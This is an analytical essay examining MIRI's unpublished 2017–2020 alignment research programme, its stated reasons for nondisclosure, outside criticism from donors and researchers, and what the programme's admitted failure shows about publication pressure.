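# MIRI's unpublished research, 2017 to 2020, as a test of freedom from publication pressure

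## The idea under test and the episode that tests it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history it did technical research on alignment, the problem of making capable AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Today it works mainly on policy and public communication. In 2017 MIRI started a research programme and kept the technical content private, and in 2018 it stopped publishing most of its other results too. Its leaders hoped, among other things, that researchers would move faster on the hardest parts of alignment if they did not have to explain their work to outsiders. By the end of 2020 the leaders had concluded that the programme had largely failed.

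The outcome bears on several alignment researchers' complaint that the need to publish and win grants draws people in their field away from the problems that matter most.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its aim then was to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within about three years Yudkowsky decided that getting such a system to share human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned to that problem more than a decade before anyone called it alignment. From 2013 its research was mostly mathematics, and it published most of what it found. This older line of work, called agent foundations, is the study of how an agent can reason about itself and the world that contains it. Standard theories of decision-making treat the agent as sharply separate from its environment, as a chess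 player is from the board. An AI system that is a physical part of the world, and far smaller than the world, can't rely on that separation. Agent foundations research produced logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

MIRI's staff worked with a deadline in mind because they feared that AI systems would become dangerously capable before anyone understood how to align them, that is, how to make them do what their developers intend. Parts of alignment have since turned out easier than researchers feared, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports, but nobody has yet worked out how to oversee systems smarter than their overseers.

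### The complaint

Researchers need jobs and money, and both tend to go to people with results that others can judge. Publication pressure is the resulting incentive to choose work that researchers can soon write up and that others can soon assess and credit. Every science has this pressure, but the worry in alignment is that the questions a person can settle and write up within a year may have little to do with whether a very capable system ends up safe.

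MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky (2022) put the idea most bluntly in *AGI ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. He wrote that almost everybody in AI safety is there "to tackle problems on which they can appear to succeed" and to publish a paper claiming success. He asked why, if such work brings funding, they would take on a harder problem at which they will fail. He also thought the field could not recognise real progress if it happened, so another billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

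That passage describes two mechanisms. One is steering, in which a researcher who would like to work on a hard problem picks an easier one because it will yield a paper. The other is selection, by which, Yudkowsky held, the field has come to consist of people who were content to work in it on those terms. A few items later he applied the same thought to celebrated scientists from other fields. They had often made their names where feedback is quick, and he doubted that they could do equally good work without it. (Feedback here means any signal that tells researchers whether their work is right or useful, from a failed proof to an outsider's criticism.) Lifting the pressure should change what people do if steering is the main problem, but if selection is, the same people may carry on much as before.

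Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director during the period under study, reached a similar verdict on the field a month later by reviewing individual plans. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) went through about a dozen approaches, many of them under their proponents' names, and asked whether each dealt with one specific difficulty. He expects that when an AI system becomes generally capable, its abilities will carry over to situations far from its training but its good behaviour will not. In his view, most of the plans either assumed this difficulty away or tried to go around it. He made exceptions for some work, including that of a few researchers with MIRI's support, but judged that most of the field's working hours went elsewhere and forecast "death by problem not assailed".

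Soares did not blame papers or grants for this neglect. Some of the people he argued with, at least as he imagined their side, doubted that the difficulty was as severe as he thought, or that it existed. This suggests a rival explanation, because a field can neglect a problem that its members think is badly posed, and removing their paper deadlines would not make them take it up. So his post is good evidence that two of MIRI's leaders saw the same neglect, but weak evidence about its cause.

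People outside MIRI share the complaint. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, whose research Soares had counted among the serious attempts, compared the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. He argued that the work that spreads among alignment researchers is work on easy problems, whether or not humanity must solve them to survive.

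All three wrote after MIRI's programme had failed. Yudkowsky had watched researchers at his own institute work for years with little need to publish, and had lost hope in the result. He still thought the wish for publishable success was ruining the field. These views are consistent, but explaining why requires separating the idea into its parts.

### Two claims

People who complain about publication pressure usually conflate two claims. The first is that the pressure changes which problems researchers work on, and the second is that removing it brings progress on the hard ones. Yudkowsky's position in 2022 is coherent because the first claim can be true while the second is false. Researchers could turn to the hard problem as soon as they are free to and still make no progress on it.

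The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the claim about choice requires comparing what the same people work on before and after the pressure lifts. MIRI is a poor case for that, because its researchers had already chosen unfashionable problems, the ones they thought hardest, while they were still publishing. MIRI released its agent foundations agenda in 2014, and four years later it admitted that most people in the area "look at us kind of funny" when its staff got excited about results like logical induction. The episode is therefore mainly a test of the claim about progress.

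The claim about progress has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that freedom from publication pressure makes progress more likely. In the strong form, this freedom is enough for able people with money and time to start making progress on hard problems.

A single failure is much weaker evidence against the claim that freedom improves a team's odds than against the stronger claim that freedom is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a team under ordinary pressure has a 5% chance of solving some hard problem in a few years, and that freedom doubles this to 10%. That would be a large benefit, yet the free team would still fail 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the other. Seeing a free team fail should therefore multiply the odds of "freedom doubles the chance of success" relative to "freedom does nothing" by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which is a small change. But if freedom is enough,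 a free and able team with sufficient time should not fail, so one clear failure would seriously damage the stronger claim. Whether MIRI's case was clear depends on how free its researchers were and how much time such a problem needs.

MIRI held the weak form. It expected its 2018 policy to bring "a significant net speed-up to our research progress", which is a claim about pace. Yudkowsky has argued against something close to the strong form, writing that nobody can pay famous geniuses $5 million each and expect great alignment work in return. None of the writers named here defends the strong form outright, but anyone who blames the slowness of alignment research entirely on papers and grants comes close.

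MIRI also meant something unusual by "progress". Its stated aim was deconfusion, which it explained as reaching the point where one can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Soares's example was infinity. A ten-year-old who asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused about the concept, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians worked out better concepts, which students can now simply learn. Deconfusion fits badly into a journal. Soares remarked that AI has no venue for announcing that one used to be confused about something and is now a little less so, and that the new understanding tends to sound obvious once put into words. His remarks are about as direct an account as exists of how publication pressure might affect MIRI's kind of work. The poor fit with journals also leaves outsiders with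 little to count when they ask whether the work succeeded.

### The episode

The main dates are these:

- April 2017: MIRI announces that it is starting exploratory research which it will not make public for the time being.
- November 2018: MIRI announces that most of its results will stay internal from now on.
- December 2020: MIRI reports that the programme it began in 2017 has largely failed.
- January 2024: MIRI announces new priorities, with policy and communication likely to rank above research.

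The chapters below use "the 2017 programme" to mean the work that MIRI called its "new research directions". MIRI was searching, partly by writing software, for foundations for building AI systems that are easier to understand and align. Its initial plan, set out in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), was to keep the work private until at least late that year and then reconsider, perhaps making some projects public.

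In November 2018 MIRI extended this privacy to most of its research, including agent foundations, by adopting a rule it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most of what its researchers found would stay inside the institute "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI added that it would usually base such a decision on a specific safety benefit it expected from the release. The rule was separate from the programme, which came about a year and a half earlier. MIRI could still publish under the rule, but somebody now had to make a case for publishing, whereas previously somebody would have had to make a case for holding back.

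MIRI had two motives for not publishing its research, and only one had to do with publication pressure. The other was fear of infohazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. Here, that means ideas that might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner.

In 2017 MIRI chose privacy almost entirely because it feared infohazards. It gave two reasons: privacy would lower the risk of hastening artificial general intelligence, and it would spare researchers from having to think through "safety tradeoffs for each new result". The second reason also concerns infohazards, though it sounds like relief from pressure, because the burden it describes is checking one's own ideas for danger. It doesn't mention reviewers, careers or grants. MIRI conceded in a footnote that the benefits of the writing process and the resulting papers often outweighed the drawbacks of writing them.

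By November 2018, MIRI had added relief from pressure to its reasons for not publishing. It expected to reach important insights faster if its researchers put exposition second and felt no "pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences". But it wrote that it did not consider this gain in focus "a major consideration on its own". It wrote far more about the worry that deconfusion work might contribute to capabilities, and about how that worry made researchers hold back from their own ideas.

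Under publication pressure, a researcher avoids a problem because it may yield no paper. Researchers at MIRI reported avoiding ideas for a different reason, which was that the ideas might turn out to be dangerous to share. Either habit could narrow a search, and one rule was meant to remove both. But researchers can be free of one pressure and still be under the other. A company laboratory may keep all its work secret and still promote staff on quick results, while a professor with tenure may publish everything without having to produce results for anyone. Had the 2017 programme succeeded, it would have been hard to tell which kind of freedom was responsible, and its failure is ambiguous in the same way.

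MIRI chose this arrangement because it thought it gave the best chance of solving alignment, not as an experiment on research incentives. There was no comparison group, such as a second team that worked on the same questions and published as it went. MIRI pursued agent foundations at the same time, but that work doesn't serve as a comparison because its problems and methods were different. By 2020, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), most of the institute's other research was also nondisclosed by default. MIRI changed in other ways over the same years. It began hiring software engineers where it had mostly wanted mathematicians, and its yearly spending rose from about $1.7 million in 2016 to a little over $7.4 million in 2020. In 2020 its staff also scattered to the countryside because of the pandemic.

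MIRI also published no measure of success for the private work in advance, although it had published predictions and scores for its public research. In the spring of 2017 Soares predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much progress the public research would make that year in each of five areas. MIRI printed his earlier predictions next to the scores he later gave. For error tolerance, he had predicted a 3 in both 2015 and 2016, and gave a score of 1 both times. At the end of 2017 MIRI (2017) candidly warned donors that calling the new work an experiment meant that most things tried would not work, but it set no threshold at which to stop. In 2018 MIRI wrote that outsiders would have to recognise its progress "mostly via abstract arguments", with few demonstrations to support them. Its researchers had their own ideas about which short-term feats would count as progress, but they did not say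 what those were.

The people who had chosen the programme also judged it a failure. When MIRI announced the failure, Soares explained that "largely failed" meant he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the work to keep their main efforts on it. Their verdict deserves weight because they knew the research far better than any outsider could and had every reason to wish for a different answer. But they were judging how much hope they had in the work, and they measured that hope against how soon they expected dangerous AI to arrive.

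## MIRI's reasons for not publishing

Soares announced the new policy and gave the reasons for it in a November 2018 post. In December 2019 MIRI still referred readers to that post for why most of its work was not public. Soares noted that other staff had supplied many of the words and ideas. He also warned that he was conveying what he believed and wasn't trying to argue every rational person into the same choice. He therefore gives little support for some of his premises, though taken together his premises make a serious case.

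### New concepts, one after another

MIRI started from the view that nobody had concepts good enough to state the alignment problem precisely. It called the work of improving those concepts "deconfusion". Soares gave an example of the confusion he had in mind. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, reasons only about a Go board, so nobody need fear that it will take over the world, however powerful its computer. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world, but it is unclear what that means. It can't require a correct picture of physics, because ancient people reasoned perfectly well without one. It might require a small model of the whole of reality, but then somebody has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard doesn't. Soares had no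 answer, and he suspected that the questions themselves were confused.

Soares thought that developers could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without answering such questions. Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding the process. It favoured traits that spread genes, yet people came to want other things and invented birth control. Soares feared that developers would reach AGI by similar trial and error and find that it pursued goals they had never chosen.

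Soares's next premise was that deconfusion is serial. Some confusions clear up only after others have, so a large field can't simply divide the job. He also believed, from his reading of the history of science, that such advances regularly come from small communities. If both beliefs are right, the pace depends on how fast a few people can think, and drawing more people into the field does little to increase it. MIRI thought most research motivated by concern about AGI already served some kind of outreach, so it preferred to take "a straight shot at the core research problems". Soares named Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, as someone else doing the same.

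This premise is in slight tension with the recruiting pitch in the same post, where Soares wrote that good engineers from many backgrounds could now speed up MIRI's new work. Both can be true, because several programmers may shorten each step even if the steps have to come in order. But a group that wants to hire has more to lose by staying out of public view than a group that only needs to work undisturbed.

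### Notebooks and equations

To argue that outsiders would lose little, Soares compared MIRI's research to the early physics of electricity and magnetism. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of phenomena by following intuitions he could not formalise, and left hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and compressed it into a few lines of mathematics. Most practical scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's current research was at the notebook stage at best, and he called most of it "a form of rambling". Even logical induction, which MIRI had finished and published, was of no practical use to machine learning researchers and was never meant to be.

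By Soares's own account, Maxwell could write his equations only because he had read Faraday. The comparison with Faraday and Maxwell is therefore a better reason to delay sharing research with general readers than to delay sharing it with everyone.

Soares also thought that outsiders were gaining little because he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why MIRI was doing the research. But he partly blamed the papers. In the footnote where he complained that AI has no venue for a result of the form "we used to be confused about X", he apologised that, as a side effect, every paper he had written for academic publication did a poor job of saying what he had been confused about and how the result made him less so. Publication pressure had affected the content of the papers, and the part MIRI cared about most had dropped out. This also weakens his inference that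 outsiders were gaining little, because the misunderstandings show that academic papers conveyed MIRI's thinking badly, and a plain account of the confusion might have done better.

Researchers have since begun to build something like the missing venue. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, announced a journal for foundational work that deserves a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. A later announcement, *The Alignment Journal* (2026), invites any conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong", and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the authors can state. The editors began with invited submissions and planned to open the journal to everyone in October 2026. The journal might well publish a finished piece of deconfusion, but it probably wouldn't publish Faraday's notebooks. When a reader asked about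 speculative philosophy that was still unclear even to its author, one of the organisers replied that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal.

Writing also takes time away from research. While working mainly on the new directions, Soares found a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks, roughly, how an agent can justify trusting a successor that reasons the way it does. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and explained that he wasn't putting much time into papers. Six months later, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) still described the paper as forthcoming.

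Soares also wrote that people don't notice how much of their attention goes to how their work will look to others until they spend a long time in a closed room, having promised themselves that nothing said there will get out soon. He suggested that isolation may help early-stage scientists by letting them slowly work out a new way of dividing up a subject, without translating each thought into the terms everyone else already uses. He added that many startup founders find it useful to work in secret, and to take money from people other than venture capitalists.

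Of MIRI's reasons, time and attention most directly concern publication pressure, but they don't require secrecy. Soares mentioned that MIRI had also been encouraging its researchers to worry less about a wide audience in their *public* work, to put exposition second, and not to shape ideas to make them easier to defend. A researcher who posts rough notes and ignores the response gets much of the same relief, provided that nobody's salary depends on the response.

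Some readers gave the argument about focus more weight than MIRI did. Rob Bensinger of MIRI shared the post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, under the title *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). Ben Pace wrote several of the dozen comments there. He called the passage on focus "trivially correct" and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on the lessons of his three years of working alone.

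### Two kinds of insight

The other half of MIRI's case concerned infohazards, and here Soares explained the problem with two analogies from mathematics.

The first is interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so small errors build up in long calculations. Interval arithmetic tracks these errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. If a quantity lies between 1.99 and 2.01, for example, the method places its square root between 1.41 and 1.42. The method takes careful thought to work out, and it provides a guarantee that ordinary computer arithmetic lacks. But it doesn't make calculations faster, so whoever discovers it runs no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which modern AI depends.

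Nobody can sort pictures of cats from other pictures with probability theory alone, and an engineer can build a program that does so while hardly thinking about probability. Yet researchers relied heavily on probability and statistics when they discovered machine learning, and they still think about their algorithms in those terms.

MIRI hoped to find a theory of "alignable optimization", a principled account of how to build powerful systems that people can aim. Soares thought that if the theory resembled interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible so that the people building capable systems would adopt it. If it resembled probability theory, spreading it might start new lines of capabilities research, and he was much less sure that publication would do good. He also thought it very hard to predict what further ideas an insight would lead to. He therefore concluded that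 MIRI should be slow to release results, with "potentially very long delays".

The argument is sound, but it depends on how much time is left before AGI. Soares acknowledged that if AGI is close, MIRI's ideas have little time to influence capabilities research, so sharing them is less dangerous. He didn't want to rely on this, because MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was and he wouldn't commit to a policy that was safe only if it was near. Still, having less time weakens the infohazard reason for secrecy and strengthens MIRI's other motive, because each gain in research speed matters more.

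### Closed rooms

Soares's most distinctive claim was that fear of infohazards limited what MIRI's researchers could think. He said many of them, himself included, flinched away from having an insight if they hadn't yet considered how it might affect AI capabilities, and they usually hadn't, because doing so takes effort. He wanted researchers without "walls within their own heads".

Soares thought that because alignment and capabilities are closely related, many ideas about alignment are only *probably* safe to share. Someone who intends to do all their research in public in effect looks only for ideas that are certainly safe, and so gives up on the rest, which might include most of the deep ideas MIRI was looking for. Anna Salamon, a board member whom Soares quoted, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although the work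 involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

David Manheim replied on LessWrong that this "very much resonates", because people in biosecurity similarly avoid talking in public about how to prevent the things they fear, in case they prompt someone to try them. He confirmed that separating what one thinks about from what one discusses has a real downside. This only partly supports MIRI, because he described a limit on what people say, while MIRI's researchers reported a limit on what they thought of in the first place.

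MIRI's evidence came from what it called "closed" research retreats and research rooms. Participants knew that no idea would leave the group, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they could think more freely there, and that their brainstorming sessions extended "further and wider". Soares didn't say how many people or sessions these reports covered, or whether anyone noticed no difference.

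Such reports are decent evidence that the inhibition was real, because people can usually tell when they have stopped worrying about something. They are much weaker evidence of research progress. Wider brainstorming helps only if it produces good ideas, and it may just produce more bad ones. A retreat also differs from an ordinary week in ways unrelated to secrecy: colleagues are together, nobody interrupts them, and they expect something to come of it. A better test would have been fairly easy to run. MIRI could have made some retreats closed and others open, and a year later asked a colleague who didn't know which ideas came from which kind to grade them. Soares described no such comparison.

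The closed rooms are also poor evidence about publication pressure in particular, because Soares gave two reasons why they help. His argument about walls is that nobody inside has to check a thought for danger before having it. His argument about focus is that nobody has to imagine how the thought will look to an audience. A researcher who feels freer in a closed room may not know which of these worries had been holding them back.

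People outside MIRI mostly heard the argument about danger. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) attributed the policy to the worry that open publishing could help bring about an unchecked superintelligent machine, and did not mention the argument about focus. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step seemed useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about what happens when an organisation takes it.

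### Leaving the decision for later

MIRI could hold results back without deciding to hide them for good. Soares accepted that useful findings would eventually have to reach the people who build AI, but he argued that MIRI would later be better able to judge which findings to develop and whether to share them with the public or only with other closed safety groups. Waiting keeps these options open because publication is hard to undo.

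He admitted that the later a result comes out, the less time others have to build on it, and the more likely somebody else is to spend months rediscovering it.

The policy also let MIRI's researchers delay thinking about whether an insight was dangerous. Previously, they had worried about this before sharing an insight even with colleagues. Under the policy, they could discuss it inside MIRI first and consider the risk only if someone wanted to release it. Soares thought this helped even when the fear turned out to be silly, and he said MIRI had already found it useful in practice.

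A year later, in a comment on a post by Evan Hubinger, Soares explained how he saw MIRI's nondisclosure-by-default rule working. Hubinger was joining MIRI as a researcher and had written about his plans; his own work would stay public by agreement. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) pointed readers to the comment and named Soares as its author. He wrote that if everyone involved in a research programme thinks it should obviously be public, then it should be, without much bureaucracy. He predicted that researchers who felt some unease about publishing would benefit greatly from the policy. He wrote that it was meant to remove "undue pressures to make publication decisions prematurely", and that MIRI did not intend to override what researchers concluded after proper thought.

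In this comment, Soares treated publication pressure mainly as a cause of bad judgements about infohazards. He observed that machine learning researchers rarely treat the risk of a result as a reason to withhold it, and that many social incentives favour publishing. He expected these incentives to make people declare their work obviously safe when the evidence didn't justify it. He wanted a workplace where a decision not to publish was socially comfortable as well as officially allowed. He did not discuss in the comment whether publication pressure also pulls researchers towards easier problems.

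### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder, and said that he expected the costs to be substantial.

| Cost | What MIRI expected |
|---|---|
| Attracting and evaluating new researchers gets harder, with fewer chances to try out collaborations | To offset some of the loss |
| Outside researchers no longer benefit from MIRI's insights as they arise | Soares was "not presently very worried" |
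| MIRI gets fewer insights and less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere | Probably to pay in full |
| Raising money gets harder, because donors see less of the work | Probably to pay in full |
| Keeping secrets has social and logistical costs | Probably to pay in full |

These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it thought others could do outreach better, and money had become less scarce.

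To make up for the first drawback, MIRI relied partly on workshops for programmers who were interested in AI risk. It ran eight in 2018, each lasting a few days with all expenses paid. By May 2019, MIRI had taken on one participant full-time and four as interns, and it thought that about ten more had a good chance of joining within a year. In December 2019, MIRI announced that it had hired five new research staff and that a sixth would start in February. The policy didn't stop MIRI from hiring, though these numbers don't show whether it deterred people from applying.

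Donald Hobson raised a version of the recruiting problem that a workshop can't easily solve. He thought AGI was probably far enough off that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. A bright young person who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, to find out whether they had the ability, and would then arrive with years of relevant thinking behind them. He accepted that MIRI shouldn't broadcast its discussions live, but suggested that it put material online once it understood an area well enough to be confident the material was safe. If a formal paper would take too long, MIRI could post rough scraps, because dedicated readers would read them anyway. This would directly address Soares's point about the effort of exposition, but it would help less with infohazards, since somebody would still have to decide what is safe.

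Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, raised the second cost as an outside researcher. He was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI agent does, for example by making it prefer actions with little impact on the world. He wrote that it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, though he understood MIRI's reasons and thought the policy might still do good. Soares had partly answered this concern in the post itself, where he called MIRI's loss of contact with outsiders who cared about the same problems "a real cost" and invited them to get in touch or consider joining. The invitation helps researchers who are willing to work at MIRI, but it does little for someone who has to write a dissertation that other people can read.

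The third cost matters most for judging the episode, because MIRI knowingly gave up much of the outside feedback that might have shown it was on the wrong track. Soares still promised engineers clear signals of the form "did my code type-check?" or "do we have a proof?", where a type-check is an automatic test that the parts of a program fit together. Researchers can use such signals to check whether a step is correct, but not whether it leads towards aligned AI.

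Two of the LessWrong comments are a small sample of the feedback MIRI might have received from outsiders. Charlie Steiner tried to imagine the alternative to today's machine learning methods that MIRI had said it was looking for. He argued that any system that recognises cats will be "pretty darn complicated", and doubted that a different kind of model could avoid this, though it might arrange the complexity into pieces small enough for a person to understand. His worry was relevant to a programme that aimed at transparency, but the technical details were private, so he could only apply it to his own guess at the alternative. John Maxwell pointed to an account of NASA having three independent teams write the same software, on the theory that all three are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. Several alignment teams might protect each other from a fatal oversight in the same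 way. Secrecy would help keep such teams independent, but they would eventually have to compare results.

Pace liked the argument from focus very much, but he called the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building the field. He supported it anyway because MIRI had said plainly that for the next several years it was trying only to make research progress.

Keeping research private also disrupted MIRI's public forecasts, a drawback Soares had not listed. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, had predicted how much progress MIRI's published research would make in 2018. A larger share of the research stayed private than he had expected, so MIRI warned readers not to take his scores as a measure of its overall progress. It declined to register predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose.

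## The outside case against unpublished research

The drawbacks Soares listed mostly affected MIRI's own work. Critics outside MIRI worried more about the people who had to decide whether to trust it. If research groups don't publish, outsiders can't tell a team close to a breakthrough from one that has been stuck for years, so donors have to rely on what they already believed. Several years without a good paper would be a warning sign in an open group, but in a closed group the policy explains the gap. Even honest researchers tend to think well of an idea they have given years to, which is partly why outside judgment is useful.

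Stopping publication was also unusual in AI. In its report on the policy, Axios noted that AI researchers routinely post their papers on a free public repository before review. It called MIRI's step the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness.

### A donor who wanted papers

Larks, a pseudonymous analyst who reviewed AI safety organisations every year for potential donors, made the critics' case most fully. He had a background in investment and compared his task to a securities analyst's, because he read what each organisation had produced that year and judged it against the budget. He was well disposed towards MIRI, where he had been a summer fellow in its early days. He had donated to it for many years and thought hardly anybody else would do its kind of research.

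Larks's worry predated the 2018 policy. When he asked MIRI for its main achievements of 2017, it pointed him to posts on its public research forum, including a solution to a problem about how agents in a game can stably model each other. He decided not to review the posts until MIRI had turned them into papers. He accepted that MIRI could fairly call academic publishing inefficient and say it existed to do what universities can't. But he thought outsiders would find loose posts extremely hard to evaluate, which was bad for funders and for people who wanted to enter the field. He warned that MIRI might produce a lot of valuable work that was "increasingly illegible from the outside". Judged by papers alone, 2017 looked like something of a down year, though MIRI's research might be speeding up if he counted the posts, and he still made a significant donation.

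This was mild, well-meant publication pressure, since a donor was giving credit for papers but not for notes. It also shows that making the posts public wasn't enough, because somebody still had to explain them, and MIRI was about to tell its researchers to put that work second.

### Explanations for silence

Larks wrote his next review a month after MIRI announced that most results would stay internal. He had understood that secret research would largely be in addition to MIRI's existing programmes, but now nearly all of MIRI's research was to be secret. He found this "very awkward to deal with".

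He conceded that researchers who had to publish might sensibly avoid risky topics that somebody needed to study, and he didn't want funding to push anyone into premature disclosure. He also granted that if saving the world required secret research, "it is not clear there is anyone much better" than MIRI to do it.

But silence has other explanations, and Larks listed some simple ones. One was "we failed to produce anything publishable". Others were that people enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they have exciting secrets, or that they are doing something bad and don't want to be caught. In his review for 2019 he added that the researchers' evident intelligence suggested they believed in their work, but that able teams had often isolated themselves and spent years on "pointless stuff". He didn't name any of these teams, and a fair test would also have to count the isolated teams that succeeded.

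Larks saw no good rule for donors to follow. Funding anyone who says that their work is important and has to be secret would invite charlatans, but refusing to would reward people for revealing dangerous ideas. Donors could rely on researchers whose moral code they understood and trusted, but he didn't think that MIRI, or many other organisations, met that standard. Employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas to themselves. The most practical idea was for major donors to read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones, though he hadn't heard whether MIRI was already doing this.

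Ben Pace, who had supported the policy in 2018, replied at length to the review for 2019. He didn't share the suspicion that MIRI was using secrecy to hide a lack of results, because it had been slow to disclose results it clearly had. For example, it had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction. Larks himself knew of a case from 2010 in which MIRI had withheld something for similar reasons and, as far as he knew, had never released it.

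This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't help the donor much, because Pace showed only that silence is compatible with success, and Larks's complaint was that it is compatible with both success and failure.

### Who had checked the open work

Pace's more interesting reply was that outsiders had lost less than they thought, because hardly anybody had checked MIRI's work while it was open. Most of academia and industry took no interest. A few people did engage, including Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, but Christiano and Dai were basically saying that they didn't see why the research would work out. Secrecy would have deprived MIRI of important criticism only if one of them had been about to prove that the approach failed, which Pace thought unlikely. He also believed that MIRI's researchers still talked to people like Christiano about as much as before,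 though he was open to correction from researchers at other laboratories.

Another commenter cited the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as an exception, because it had evaluated MIRI and given it a large sum because of the logical induction paper. Pace agreed, and recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's work before that paper. He said that, for reasons like this, he would like MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years.

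Pace gave too little weight to the exception. One careful reading of one good paper changed a doubtful funder's mind, which can't happen if the paper is unpublished. He was probably right that the average MIRI paper got little scrutiny, but even rare outside checks can be the main way to tell good research from bad.

Pace and Larks also disagreed about what evidence a donor should use. Pace had asked whether MIRI's leaders thought clearly about AI, and had decided that they did. He had never relied on outside experts to check MIRI for him. Larks distrusted this way of giving in general. He worried that funders who look for brilliant people end up over-funding skilled talkers and their own friends, and he put more weight on past results. Secrecy therefore removes nearly all the evidence for a donor like Larks, but little of it for one like Pace.

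### Judging by what is public

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher whom MIRI funded but who spoke only for herself, thought it fair to judge an organisation by its public output alone. She argued that a donor can do this whether or not the organisation has other output, so a policy of secrecy shouldn't disqualify it. She compared secret work to management overhead. Every charity spends some money on things that don't directly produce a benefit, and a sensible donor asks whether the visible results are worth the total cost.

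Kosoy made most of her own work public. She didn't pursue lines of research that she thought would increase risk, which is close to the habit Soares wanted MIRI's researchers to break.

Kosoy's rule is fair and easy to apply, but it is hard on MIRI because it treats a large secret programme as all overhead until it releases something. Larks reviewed two papers led by MIRI in 2019 and called one excellent. It examined how a trained AI system might itself become an optimiser, with aims that differ from those it was trained for. MIRI spent about $6 million that year. A donor who thinks those papers and a few blog posts are worth $6 million can give on that basis. Anyone else has to assign some value to the closed work, and so faces Larks's problem again.

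### Losses to the field

Larks also objected that MIRI might be hiding the field's best work. He thought AI safety grew by solving interesting problems, which attracted people and gave the subject prestige. If the best results stayed private, the field would look unproductive, and talented people would go elsewhere.

Larks worried in successive paragraphs that MIRI had no good research and that it was hiding the best research, which Pace found funny. The two worries are compatible, because someone who can't see the research has to allow for both possibilities. If the research is poor, donors are wasting their money, and if it is good, other researchers are missing out on useful ideas.

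Pace had a better argument from his own experience as a reader. MIRI's researchers had worked for years on problems he didn't understand, and he thought he had wasted most of the time he spent trying to follow their work. They had once written a batch of formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a field suddenly formed around them, but hardly anyone read the papers or built on them. Pace felt he understood what the technical work was about only after Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski published *Embedded Agency*, an illustrated explanation of MIRI's agent foundations research, in 2018. So he didn't mind if MIRI again went quiet for three or four years until it had something it could explain well.

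His experience supports publishing less often and explaining more. It is weaker support for not publishing at all, since a publication about the older line of research finally won him over. Pace thought that secrecy was "pretty bad from the perspective of public discourse". He wrote that people who worried about AI had noticed good reasons to stop saying what they thought in public, but weren't planning for how public discussion would survive their silence.

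### What the admission of failure settles

Larks's giving changed with the policy. He published his decision each year in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. In 2018 he wrote that he could not "in good faith" donate to MIRI because of its lack of disclosure, though he also cited its large budget and reserves. He said nearly the same in 2019. In 2020 he was more positive, writing that MIRI seemed to have good people and a good track record, and that the little it released was strong. But he still wouldn't back a large organisation that had gone many years without giving tangible evidence.

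Days after Larks posted that review, MIRI reported that the 2017 programme had largely failed, and he added a note with the news. A year later he wrote that the failure didn't significantly change his opinion of MIRI, because he had never given the secret programme much credit. He was still unsure what MIRI did, and asked "isn't that MIRI?" when Yudkowsky publicly wished for a small secret team of good machine learning researchers to try out ideas that would probably fail.

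Larks had claimed that outsiders couldn't tell whether MIRI's research was succeeding. MIRI's admission that its main programme hadn't worked supports that claim fairly well, because neither he nor Pace had predicted the failure. A year earlier, Pace had expected that MIRI's researchers were "largely chugging along", with more direction and focus than before. Larks's first explanation for the silence had been a lack of results, but his decision to withhold his money deserves no credit as a forecast. He never offered it as one, and he would have made the same decision if the programme had been about to succeed.

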